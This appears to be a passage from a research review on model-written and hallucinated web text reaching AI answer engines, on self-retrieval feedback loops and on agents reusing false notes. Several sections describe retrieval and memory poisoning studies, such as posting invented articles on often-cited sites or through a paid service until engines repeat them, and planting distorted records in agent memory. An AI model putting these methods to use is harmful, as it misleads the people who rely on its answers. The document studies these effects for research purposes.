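Answering models are probably at least as likely to accept a single hallucinated claim as a planted one. Language models write probable text, so their false dates and doses tend to be believable enough to be accepted. They also hallucinate most about obscure facts, which other models are unlikely to have learned well either. A hallucinated page usually supports its error throughout, unlike a true passage in which someone has swapped one name. The results in *Blinded by Generated Contexts* are consistent with this, since GPT-4 got four out of five questions wrong when given both a hallucinated passage and a correct one.

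A typical hallucinated document may still do less harm than a planted one, because it may be partly or entirely true. Hallucinations are also less coordinated. A researcher who plants five documents makes them all support the same answer, but a model's guesses can differ each time, as DeepSeek-V3's did when it was asked for Kalai's birthday. Several hallucinated pages on one subject might therefore contradict each other, although models often make the same mistakes.

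Ordinary search results are also messier than test passages. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) collected web evidence on real claims that fact-checkers had reviewed. Half of the automatically retrieved passages had no clear stance on the claim or too little information to settle it. The passages also conflicted with the model's own knowledge much less often than those in artificial test sets. In one such set, 97% of the supporting passages contradicted the answer Llama 3.1 8B had given without them. Hagström and colleagues conclude that artificial tests exaggerate how strongly models rely on the text they are given.

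However, fewer conflicts don't necessarily mean fewer errors. If the answering model learned the same falsehood as the model that wrote the page, there is no conflict to detect. Retrieval can then add a citation to an answer that would have been wrong anyway. Experiments that start from questions the model answers correctly leave these cases out.

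## How much model-written and false text do answer engines already read?

Answer engines, the chatbots and search tools that answer questions from web pages, already read a lot of model-written text. In June 2026, a detector classified 43% of the pages that ChatGPT cited in one test as at least partly AI-generated. It is much less clear how much of that text is false. Auditors have found many claims in AI search summaries that the cited pages don't support, but this doesn't show how many claims are false, because an unsupported claim can be true and a cited page can be wrong. None of these studies measures how much accuracy answer engines lose by reading hallucinated pages.

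### Model-written pages on the web

About 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The study sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies a large part of the web. The share was close to zero before 2022. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

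Any such estimate has to allow for the detector's mistakes. If p is the true share of AI pages, s the share of those that the detector catches and w the share of human-written pages that it wrongly flags, then

share flagged = p × s + (1 − p) × w

Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written pages and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 20% of pages are AI-written, it also flags 20%, but only because the AI-written pages it misses and the other pages it wrongly flags each make up 4% of the total. If 2% are AI-written, it flags 6.5%, more than three times the true share. Visokay and colleagues estimated the rate of wrong flags (w) from pages captured before 2022, when models had written hardly any of the web, and the share of AI-written pages caught (s) from texts of known authorship. They used two detectors and let the error rates vary with language and other features of the page.

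The AI share varies a lot across the web. It was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. On .com sites it was 29.5%, compared with about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. It was 27.5% on the sites that other sites link to least, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, and 11.6% on the most-linked sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive.

Pew Research Center found a much lower share in *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026). It ran one of the same detectors on 490,000 English pages and found signs of AI authorship on about 10% of pages from July 2026, as Search Engine Journal reported in *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*. Pew didn't correct this figure for AI text the detector missed. But the detector would have to miss about seven in ten AI pages for that alone to explain the difference from 33%, so there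 are probably other reasons too. One may be page length, since Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. For now, the share of English pages written with AI could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to a third.

Model-written text is more common on newer pages. Pew Research Center found signs of AI on 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's launch, although only 10 to 15% of the pages it sampled had a date. In *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), the search-marketing firm Graphite examined 55,400 English articles and estimated that about half of new ones are model-written. That share rose sharply at first but stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. This is compatible with the continuing rise that Visokay and colleagues found, because if half of all new articles are model-written, each year's articles still raise the average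 for a web full of older pages.

Estimates also depend on what counts as AI text. Ahrefs, another search-marketing firm, found in 2025 that 74% of new pages included some AI content (cited in *DeGenTWeb*, 2026), while Graphite counted only articles that were mainly AI-generated. Neither definition quite fits the problem of hallucinations, which depends on whether a model supplied the facts. An article that a person researched and a model polished can count as AI text, even though it is less likely to contain invented facts.

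Publications with editors seem to have less model-written text. Visokay and colleagues cite a study of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025, which found AI use in roughly 9% of the articles, mostly in small local papers. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) report that their detectors flagged more than 5% of the English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024, at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of older articles.

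### Model-written pages that ChatGPT cites

The share of AI text on the web doesn't show how much of it reaches an answer. To estimate that, Druck and Smith collected the pages that ChatGPT cited for about 1,000 questions in January 2026, then repeated the exercise in June. They ran the pages through GPTZero, a commercial detector. The table shows the percentage that it classified as AI-generated:

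| Type of question | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 38.9 | 42.7 |
| Comparisons, such as the best restaurants in a city | 41.1 | 45.8 |
| General questions, such as how to improve a personal brand | 20.6 | 27.5 |

The overall figures mostly reflect the 843 comparison questions, since there were only 159 general ones. If both types had equal weight, the shares would be about 31% in January and 37% in June. The overall rise of 3.8 points also understates the growth. It is smaller than the rise for either type because general questions accounted for more of the cited pages in June.

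Druck and Smith left out factual questions with one correct answer, so the 43% may not apply to such questions. Most experiments on hallucinated text have used questions of this kind. Many comparison questions are about products and businesses, and companies have an obvious reason to mass-produce pages on those subjects.

They also counted pages that GPTZero labelled "Mixed" as AI-generated, so the total includes pages that people partly wrote. Their margins of error, about ±1 percentage point for the overall figures, reflect chance variation in the sample but not GPTZero's mistakes. Both authors work for Graphite, which has a commercial interest in what answer engines cite, so their result is not an independent check on Graphite's estimate for new articles, which relied on similar methods.

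Even so, answer engines plausibly cite AI text more often than its share of the web would suggest, because they favour recent pages. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, a 2026 study of two million AI citations, found that the median age of a cited page was 5.1 months for Claude and 8.0 months for ChatGPT. About half of new articles in that period were model-written. ChatGPT cites slightly less AI text than that share would suggest, so the 43% isn't evidence that it prefers such text.

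### Audits of AI search summaries

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) checked whether Google's generated summaries match the pages they cite. In March and April 2026, they entered 55,393 trending searches and received 7,583 overviews. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each one with the full text of the cited pages. Two people reviewed a sample of 100 verdicts and agreed with 98.

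The cited pages didn't support 11.0% of the claims. For 7.0% of all claims, no cited page mentioned the point. A cited page contradicted the claim in 2.7% of cases, and the cited pages conflicted with each other in 1.4%. One overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, while the cited pages described a loop around it without entering orbit. About 58% of the overviews contained at least one unsupported claim.

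Some of these claims were probably supported. The researchers didn't collect posts from social media or video sites, which the overviews often cited. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts were also wrongly counted as unsupported because the pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them.

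In a second audit, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. They estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that had a citation. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. Xu and colleagues had found support for a much higher share of health claims, 95%, but their sample included only 74 health overviews.

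Agnoli and colleagues' audit used long, conversational questions from a medical benchmark, while Xu and colleagues' used popular searches. Xu and colleagues also compared each claim with every page in the overview, which made them more likely to find support than if they had checked only the pages cited for that statement. It isn't clear how much each difference matters. The "one in nine" figure therefore applies to one kind of search and one way of checking, and shouldn't be read as a general error rate for AI summaries.

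Neither figure measures how many claims were false. Agnoli and colleagues tested accuracy separately by having GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians. For questions where the physicians had listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews made such a claim. Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate than the others.

That makes sense if some cited pages are wrong or leave out what a patient needs to know. An overview that faithfully repeated the blog post about Weldborough's hot springs would be rated fully supported. These audits mainly catch errors that the answering model adds and can miss errors it copies from a page. Neither research team checked whether a person or a model had written the cited pages.

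The quality of the sources is only slightly reassuring. Xu and colleagues scored news and information sites for credibility from 0 to 1. The sites that the overviews cited averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of results, but the first three links averaged slightly higher than the cited sites. Credible sources also didn't reliably lead to better-supported claims.

Measuring the loss of accuracy would require knowing which wrong answers would have been right without the hallucinated pages. The 2023 GenRead experiment tested this by asking the same questions with and without the generated documents. An outside auditor can't remove pages from Google's index, and a wrong overview may have several causes.

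### Invented references and experts

Some false text is easier to identify because it names a source that anyone can look up. Hale (2026) reported in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* that the consulting firm KPMG had published a report on AI containing numerous hallucinations. GPTZero, whose detector Druck and Smith used, warned at the time that hallucinated citations were becoming more common, but it sells detection software and so benefits from concern about the problem.

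Academic papers also contain hallucinated citations. In January 2026, GPTZero reported finding 100 of them in 51 of the 4,841 papers it scanned from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. That is about 1% of the papers, all of which had passed peer review. These citations show that model-written text can get past both authors and reviewers, though an invented reference doesn't make a paper's results wrong. Invented facts are harder to find than invented titles, so a count of false references probably understates the number of documents with hallucinated content.

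Such documents could mislead answer engines more than an ordinary blog post would, since the agents that Zhu and colleagues tested found false documents more persuasive when they looked like research papers. A hallucination in a well-known firm's report similarly benefits from its professional presentation, whatever the quality of the rest of the report.

News sites can also create an online record of people who don't exist. In June 2026, Techdirt published a complaint from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, that News-USA Today had quoted five invented EFF experts in two months. One of the articles was about police use of license plate cameras, and people might well search for the EFF's views on that subject. Techdirt doesn't report that any answer engine repeated the quotes, so the case shows only that such text gets published.

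Answer engines can also make up sources. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025) describes a test in which researchers gave eight AI search tools 200 excerpts each from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools were wrong more than half the time (Nolan, 2025, *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time*). More than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 had made-up or broken links (Search Engine Land, *AI search engines often make up citations and answers*).

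The task was unusual and the tools are now old, so these rates don't describe current systems. But they show how a search answer can add another false reference to the web if someone copies the answer into an article without opening the link.

### Mistakes that reached a search answer

The clearest traced cases date from 2023. In September, Benj Edwards reported for Ars Technica that Google was showing users the claim that eggs can be melted. The claim appeared in a featured snippet, an extract from a web page that Google displays above the other results. Google had taken it from the question-and-answer site Quora, which had published a language model's answer to a question about melting eggs.

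Like the blog post about Weldborough, the Quora page closely matched the question, and probably few other pages did. Google's software then copied the text directly, so the mistake reached users without a second model having to reproduce it.

Another snippet from 2023 stated that no African country's name begins with K, then mentioned Kenya in the next sentence. The text came from a page that reproduced a ChatGPT answer. As with Daniel Griffin's posts about Claude Shannon, the search engine used quoted chatbot output as a source.

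People noticed these mistakes because they were absurd. A wrong date or drug dose could get into an answer the same way without being noticed, and tracing it would require evidence that a model had written the original page. We therefore can't tell from the few documented cases whether such mistakes are rare. Both cases also involved extracts, whereas Google's AI Overviews now combine several pages, which gives the system more chances both to detect a contradiction and to add an error.

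Newer systems have similarly repeated human jokes as fact. In February 2025, a Google AI Overview presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as true, according to *New sources of inaccuracy*. Google also repeated a parody paper's description of "Kyloren syndrome", named after a *Star Wars* character. The Decoder, in *Google's AI Overview confidently presents made-up disease as medical fact*, reported that ChatGPT's search identified the paper as satire and Perplexity didn't cite it. Whether a false page misleads users can therefore depend on which answer engine they use.

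### How quickly an invention can spread

Researchers can measure the speed of this process by inventing something and waiting for it to appear in answers. Liu, Hong and colleagues did this in April 2026 with ten answer engines, including ChatGPT, Google's AI search and several Chinese services (*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, 2026). They had ChatGPT draft articles about an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion on an existing subject, then edited the drafts and added distinctive details to look for later. They posted each article on nine sites that the engines already cited often, such as Medium and WeChat.

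Eight of the ten engines cited the invented concept within a week. Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, did so on the first day, while ChatGPT took a few days. The percentages in this table count responses only from the engines that cited the topic, starting on the day they first did so:

| Topic | Engines that cited it | Responses that cited it | Responses that repeated an added detail |
|---|---|---|---|
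| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Opinion on an existing subject | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

The opinion competed with other pages on its subject, which may explain why it spread less. This supports the idea that a false page spreads most when no other page covers its topic. But the product was also new to the web and still reached only three engines, so a lack of competition can't be the whole explanation.

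The researchers then tried ten more inventions, including places, foods and products, with just three posts for each. Nine were cited, each by three to eight engines. Across all the responses that week, 32% cited one of the posts and 29% repeated an added detail. The weak results for the first product and the opinion therefore weren't typical of the study.

A hallucination would usually spread less easily than these inventions. The researchers chose the sites carefully, gave the articles features such as statistics and question-and-answer sections, and asked about each invention directly. Ordinary users would rarely ask about a concept nobody had heard of, though they might ask about hot springs near a real town.

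The choice of site made a large difference. In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues posted articles about little-known places on sites the engines cited often and on sites they rarely cited. One article on an often-cited site was enough to get a response. The most successful of the rarely cited sites needed 20 articles, and a self-hosted WordPress blog got no citations in a week even with 40. AI text is most common on the web's least-linked sites, so much of it may reach answer engines much later or not at all.

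Popular sites don't necessarily keep such text out. On average, about 13 of the 20 sites that each engine cited most let ordinary users publish. Some services also post articles for a fee. Liu and colleagues paid one of them $14 to publish material about an invented research method, and it put up 13 posts within half an hour. Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its made-up details within another hour.

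An earlier test took longer but used far less convincing text. In 2024, the researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström posted two papers about an invented disease, one of which stated outright that it was made up. Within weeks, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and ChatGPT were treating the disease as real, according to ThePrint. Smithsonian Magazine reported in *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake* that some scientists also cited the papers. Both tests show that a false claim can reach several answer engines before anyone corrects it, but they are too different to show whether the engines have become easier to fool.

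Deleting the source of a false claim doesn't always remove the claim from answers right away. Liu and colleagues deleted the articles from their first test after 11 days and kept asking questions for four more days. Citations fell, but Doubao was still citing the invented concept on the last day.

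## What happens when answers are published and retrieved again?

When a system retrieves its own published answers, its later answers become more alike, but not necessarily less accurate. In the main experiment on factual questions, model-written text pushed human-written text out of the search results over ten rounds, yet the share of correct answers hardly changed. The wrong answers became much harder to correct, however. A larger study from 2026 found that answers to open-ended questions usually became nearly identical, but it didn't measure whether they were true.

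### Ten rounds of answering and re-indexing

*Spiral of Silence* takes its name from a theory about public opinion, in which people who think they are in the minority keep quiet and so make the majority look even larger. The researchers applied the idea to human-written pages that drop out of search results. They built a self-contamination loop using 200 questions from each of four benchmarks: Natural Questions, WebQuestions, TriviaQA and PopQA, which has many questions on obscure subjects. The loop worked as follows:

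1. The corpus starts with only human-written text.
2. Five models (GPT-3.5 and four open models with 6 to 14 billion parameters) each write a 100-word background document for every question from memory, much as in the GenRead setting. These documents go into the corpus.
3. A retriever finds five documents for each question.
4. Each model reads those five and writes a new 100-word document that answers the question.
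5. The researchers delete giveaway phrases such as "As an AI language model" and add the new documents to the index.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat, for ten rounds in all.

Each round added 4,000 documents, five for each of the 800 questions. The researchers ran the loop with ten search set-ups, ranging from BM25 alone to dense retrievers with a reranker.

The first batch of model-written documents tended to improve retrieval. The table shows the percentage of questions for which at least one of the top five documents contained an accepted answer, averaged over the ten set-ups.

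| Benchmark | Human-written corpus | With the first model-written documents |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 68.7 | 69.0 |
| WebQuestions | 61.9 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA | 70.9 | 83.0 |
| PopQA | 62.6 | 63.9 |

The answers improved on TriviaQA but got worse on Natural Questions and PopQA with the retrievers other than BM25.

The gains in retrieval didn't last. From the first round to the last, top-five accuracy fell by an average of 21.4% on Natural Questions and 19.4% on PopQA. These are probably relative changes, like other percentages in the paper. If so, accuracy on Natural Questions fell from about 69% to 54%, well below its level before any model-written text was added to the corpus.

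Human-written text also fell below 10% of the top 50 results on every benchmark. This is partly due to the experiment's design, because by the tenth round each question had about 50 model-written documents created specifically for it, enough to fill all 50 places. But the retrievers still had to rank those documents above the human-written ones, and most did so from the start. When each question had only five model-written documents, these documents took 81% of the top five places on Natural Questions with BGE, a dense retriever, and 34% with BM25.

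Despite all this, the models gave about as many correct answers at the end as at the beginning.

### Why accuracy stayed level

In the early rounds, the top five results for a question often included some documents with the right answer and some without it. Each model used these documents to write an answer, which became one more right or wrong document that the next search could find. By the tenth round, the results for correctly answered questions nearly always contained the right answer, and the results for the others almost never did.

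Retrieval can get worse without affecting the answers. Suppose a system answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the top five documents contain the right answer for all 60. They also contain it for 15 of the 40 questions the system gets wrong, but the model doesn't use it. Top-five accuracy is 75%. If the loop pushes the correct documents for those 15 questions out of the top five, top-five accuracy falls to 60%, but the system still answers 60 questions correctly because it was already getting those 15 wrong. Retrieving more correct documents for the 60 questions it already answers correctly can't raise either score.

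The errors therefore became stable but not more numerous. Many answers switched between right and wrong around the second round, but fewer than 1% switched from one round to the next after that. A better model, or a person reading down the list of results, could have used the 15 documents in the example. Once those documents drop out of the results, a wrong answer is unlikely to be corrected.

The accuracy score may also miss some of the damage, because it counts a 100-word document as correct if an accepted answer appears anywhere in it. Other statements in the document could be false, and the loop could pass them on without changing the score. A slow decline of a point or two would also be hard to detect with 200 questions per benchmark.

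In another version of the experiment, the researchers replaced the first batch with documents that supported planted false answers. This immediately did a lot of damage, and on Natural Questions and PopQA the models gave the planted answer more often than the correct one. Over the following rounds, the loop didn't amplify or eliminate even these deliberate falsehoods, and the number of correct answers rose slightly. The researchers suggest that the models' own knowledge and the remaining human-written text corrected some of the errors.

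### When every answer becomes the same

Druck and Smith studied whether answers become less varied when they are repeatedly published and retrieved. They used only open-ended questions, because correct answers to a factual question all agree. Most of the 1,019 questions were comparisons, such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?"

In each round, a model wrote ten responses to a question from a set of references, which at first were pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited. The model then expanded one or more of the responses into online articles, with instructions not to change the answer. These articles were self-authored references for the next round. There were three designs:

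- In Replace All, ten rounds long, new articles replaced every reference after each round.
- In Replace One, a new article replaced one of the original references each round. None of the originals were left by the tenth of the 20 rounds.
- In Search, each new article joined a pool that also kept the originals. A search tool picked the ten most relevant excerpts from the pool, and this went on for up to 30 rounds.

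Druck and Smith counted a comparison question as collapsed if all ten responses named exactly the same things. For more general questions, they had GPT-5.2 compare pairs of responses and counted a collapse if every pair it checked said essentially the same thing. By these definitions, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%) ended in collapse. The table gives the percentage of questions that had collapsed at the start and at the end.

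| Design and model | Comparisons, start | Comparisons, end | General, start | General, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3.0 | 88.1 | 29.8 | 91.2 |
| Replace One, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3.0 | 88.1 | 21.1 | 94.7 |
| Replace One, Gemini 3 Pro | 3.3 | 80.0 | 6.7 | 68.9 |
| Replace One, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.7 | 91.7 | 11.1 | 97.8 |
| Search, GPT-5.2 Chat | 2.0 | 77.2 | 31.6 | 75.4 |
| Search, GPT-5.2 | 7.0 | 73.9 | 7.8 | 83.3 |

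Responses to 22.8% of the comparison questions had already collapsed after a single self-authored reference replaced one of the originals, and 28.7% had collapsed after self-authored references replaced all of them. In a control run without self-authored references, the responses didn't collapse.

The names that survived depended partly on chance. The final lists differed across nine runs of the Twitch question. In one simulation, the streamer xQc went from half of the responses to all of them, while Ninja, who had appeared often, disappeared. Half-Life was in all ten of the first responses about the best video games of all time, but in none by the tenth round. Someone who asked the question several times at that point would get the same list each time and might therefore think it was reliable.

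One cause is that a name usually appeared in a larger share of the responses than of the references. Popular names therefore became more common in the new articles, and then even more common in the responses based on those articles. Questions whose first responses were longer and named more things were somewhat less likely to collapse.

None of these results show that falsehoods increase. Choosing the best streamer is a matter of opinion, and a list can lose variety without containing any mistakes. If one response recommended a restaurant that doesn't exist, an article based on it could spread the mistake to later responses, but the study doesn't report how often anything like that happened.

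### Do models favour their own articles?

A single self-authored reference had a disproportionate influence. Early in the Replace One simulations, models cited self-authored references 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for original references generated by AI and 7.4% for original references written by people. AI authorship alone therefore made little difference.

To check whether the self-authored articles were simply better, Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 score every reference from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. Self-authored references scored higher on most of them, particularly on answering the question directly, but the two groups tied on accuracy. Among references with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model still cited 38.2% of the self-authored ones and 13.3% of the originals. In a regression controlling for all eight scores, self-authored references had an advantage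 of 26 percentage points.

Druck and Smith think the likely explanation is self-bias, a model's preference for its own answers and style. But each article also combined information from several of the competing references, because it expanded an answer the model had put together from them. The scores may not fully capture this advantage. Cutting the articles into smaller excerpts made collapse less common, which suggests that completeness matters. Testing articles by a different model would help separate the two explanations, but Druck and Smith haven't done this yet.

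Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 paraphrase human-written passages, then gave each model pairs of passages and checked which one it used. When the content was the same, neither model consistently favoured its own paraphrases. When the model's own passage contained a false answer and the human passage contained the true one, GPT-3.5 used the true answer about 70% of the time and Llama 2 used it 67 to 81% of the time. The researchers concluded that hallucinations are less likely to influence later answers.

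Two of their other tests are less reassuring. When GPT-3.5 wrote passages from a question and its answer rather than paraphrasing existing text, it preferred those passages to human ones 86% of the time on Natural Questions and 75% on MS MARCO. Llama 2 showed no consistent preference. When both passages were false, GPT-3.5 chose its own about 63 to 64% of the time on Natural Questions, compared with 49 to 57% across all pairs in which both passages were true or both were false.

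Both tests are closer to a self-contamination loop than the main test. A published answer is written for a particular question, and after several rounds in *Spiral of Silence*, the wrongly answered questions had hardly any true passages left in their top results. Even in the main test, GPT-3.5 used its own false passage about 30% of the time, and in a loop each of those answers could become another false document.

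### Several models sharing one corpus

On the real web, most of the model-written text that a system retrieves will come from other models. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Web Dynamics*, simulated this with three small models from American, Chinese and French companies (Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek 7B and Mistral 7B). The shared corpus began with 20 posts about cryptocurrencies, of which seven were positive, seven neutral and six negative. In each round, every model read a random half of the corpus and wrote one sentence on Bitcoin's prospects, which was then added to the corpus.

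After *t* rounds, the share of model-written posts was

3t / (20 + 3t)

After 60 rounds, that comes to 90%. The researchers turned the models' answers into vectors and measured the average distance between the three models. The combined distance fell from about 20 to about 5. In the first round, Llama predicted a stable price of around $30,000, while Mistral wrote about regulation and new digital currencies. By the last round, all three gave nearly the same sentence about mainstream adoption, institutional integration and regulatory decisions, "while facing market volatility and security concerns."

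Because the models read randomly chosen posts, neither source bias in ranking nor a search system's preference for certain pages was needed for their answers to converge. Wang and colleagues also analysed a simpler mathematical version. In it, each model is a mixture of fixed opinions, and the weights of those opinions shift in every round towards a sample of *k* items from the shared corpus. Under some simplifying assumptions, the expected difference between two models' weights changes like this:

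next difference ≈ (1 − 1/k)ᵏ × current difference

For large samples, the multiplier is about 0.37, so the gap shrinks by nearly two-thirds each round. The models move towards each other, but the equation has no term for truth, so they may not move towards correct answers.

The mathematical version is only an analogy for retrieval, because it changes the models as well as the documents. The experiment with real models used a single question with no right answer, and each model read half the corpus instead of the few passages a search system would supply. Wang and colleagues describe the convergence as neither good nor bad in itself, but it suggests that having several AI companies won't necessarily keep answers diverse if their models all read the same pages.

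### How this differs from model collapse

Model collapse works through training, but it has one cause in common with these loops: each round starts from a limited sample of the previous one. If a share *q* of the documents on a subject contains a certain answer, the chance that a random sample of *M* documents misses that answer completely is

(1 − q)ᴹ

An answer found in 10% of the documents has a 35% chance of being missing from a sample of ten, but practically no chance of being missing from a sample of 1,000. Because retrieval often supplies ten documents or fewer, it could cause a more dramatic collapse than training, as Druck and Smith point out.

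Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that if each generation is only a random sample of the one before, a single answer must eventually take over. The chance that a given answer takes over equals its share at the start. This may help explain the stable accuracy in *Spiral of Silence*. Suppose that for each of 100 questions, 70% of the documents are right. After enough rounds of random sampling, about 70 questions would have only right documents and about 30 only wrong ones, so the overall share of right documents would still be about 70%. The loop in *Spiral of Silence* wasn't random, since the retrievers ranked the documents and the models had knowledge of their own, but the outcome was similar. A consistent preference for true or false text would raise or lower the overall share of right documents.

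The two processes differ most in what happens when the original text is kept. Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, each time on text generated by the previous version. The model got worse at predicting real text, but only slightly if a random 10% of the original data stayed in each training set. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse does not occur when model-written data accumulates alongside the real data instead of replacing it.

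Researchers still disagree about how far this protection goes. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that the harm generally persists unless the share of model-written data shrinks towards zero. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, a model can avoid collapse even as the share of real data vanishes, as long as each round has enough data. Researchers also define collapse differently. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Some count any loss of performance, while others require errors to grow without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many of the most alarming results depend on the unrealistic assumption that developers delete all their old data.

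Keeping the original text helps much less in retrieval than in training. *Spiral of Silence* never deleted a human-written document, yet human text lost most of its places in the search results. Most questions also collapsed in the Search design, which kept every original reference in its pool. Training can use the whole collection, but an answering model receives only the top few results. A human-written page that ranks 51st can't help a model that is given five documents, even if the page stays in the index.

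A model in a retrieval loop can still use what it learned before the loop began, which probably helped keep accuracy stable.

### How realistic are the loops?

The simulations add no new human-written text after the start, so the human share can only fall. If people add *h* documents on a subject in each round and models add *m*, the human share of the corpus eventually approaches

h / (h + m)

If equal numbers of new human and generated texts were added, the generated share of the corpus would settle at one half, though its share of the top results could be lower. Druck and Smith left out new human text because they would have had to guess too many numbers, such as how much people publish and how well it ranks.

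*Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) includes the publication and later retrieval of AI answers in a mathematical model of an online archive, with some values fitted to Wikipedia. With a moderate amount of AI text, the modeled archive could keep growing in size and quality. When AI text dominated and people relied too heavily on AI answers, the model reached tipping points after which human skill and the archive both declined. These results show what could happen if the equations are right, but they aren't a forecast.

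AI answers may also reduce the supply of human text. Publishers have traditionally let search engines use their pages in return for visitors, but an answer engine can use a page without sending any. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) cites an estimate that Google's AI Overviews cut daily traffic to affected Wikipedia articles by about 15%. Some publishers have responded by blocking such systems or withdrawing their collections. The text people still write isn't always independent of the models. A journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes about them in their own words adds the model's choices to the corpus.

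The simulations also make published answers easy to find. Replace All and Replace One put self-authored references straight into the prompt. The Search design has to retrieve them, but only from a small pool of pages on the same question. *Spiral of Silence* searches a large corpus, but it publishes five answers to every question in every round. On the real web, people publish only a small fraction of the answers they get, and answer engines may never cite the sites where those answers appear. Loops should therefore run much more slowly there, and mostly on popular questions.

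The amount of model-written text can grow without creating a feedback loop. In the content-farm test by Yu and colleagues, the model went back to the original web pages for every article, so later articles couldn't build on mistakes in earlier ones. A writer who goes back to the original sources prevents a loop in the same way.

The last of the main assumptions is that the models never improve. The researchers behind *Spiral of Silence* tested it by starting with models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters and moving to larger ones after the third and seventh rounds. They used BM25 and two of the benchmarks:

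| Measure (%) | Natural Questions, first round | Natural Questions, last round | WebQuestions, first round | WebQuestions, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.5 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 44.2 |
| Right answer in the top 20 results | 68.5 | 47.5 | 66.0 | 58.5 |
| Human text in the top five | 77.7 | 5.8 | 87.0 | 19.2 |

Better models gave more correct answers, but the search results continued to get worse. The smallest model wrote nothing after the third round, yet its documents still filled 12.5% of the top five places on Natural Questions at the end, close to GPT-3.5's 13.5%. A newer model may make fewer mistakes, but it can still retrieve older models' mistakes.

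## What happens when an agent retrieves its own notes?

An agent that saves its conclusions as notes can retrieve the same wrong note many times, and each answer based on it may become another wrong note. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) found that an agent's notes on a single fact usually ended up either mostly true or mostly false, and were mostly false far more often when the fact was invented than when it was real. Checking a new note against its source keeps some errors out, but comparing it with the agent's other notes can preserve an error that most of them share.

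### A small corpus with one author

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, often with tools such as web search. It can read only a limited amount of text at once, so many agents save notes outside the model. A note might record what a user said, what a document contained or why an earlier attempt failed. When a new question comes up, a retriever searches the notes and adds a few relevant ones to the prompt, as it would with web pages. The notes are therefore a small retrieval corpus that the agent writes itself.

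An agent is more likely to retrieve a wrong answer from its own notes than from the public web, because it often saves notes automatically and may have only a few other notes on the same subject. If it saves the wrong address for a customer and looks it up for 50 deliveries, all 50 can go to the wrong place.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a faulty rule in an agent's memory can affect the way it handles later tasks. When the agent summarises what it learned from those tasks, it can include the faulty rule in its new notes.

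*Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent that wrote a false belief in its own notes without anyone planting it. Agents learned to build towers in a game by keeping notes, and this one recorded that it had to throw the blocks into place, although it could have placed them. When the researchers erased that belief from its notes, its tallest towers got significantly taller. Other agents recorded different false beliefs, and some recorded none.

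*MemDoctor* (2026) measured the effect of planting errors in the memory of an agent built on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Distorting a record raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points, and the agent quoted the distorted record in 97% of those wrong answers. At the end of the conversation, 80% of the distortions were still in memory. The damage depended on whether the agent had other evidence.

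A false note can even override a correct calculation. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose memory had come to associate the word "Tuesday" with doubling. Given a maths problem that mentioned Tuesday, the agent identified the correct answer, 61, but doubled it and answered 122.

Some agents regularly rewrite their whole memory instead of adding to it, which gives them a chance to drop mistakes. But *KEEPER* (2026) reports that false claims can persist through repeated rewrites, because each version is based on the last.

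### Where the errors come in

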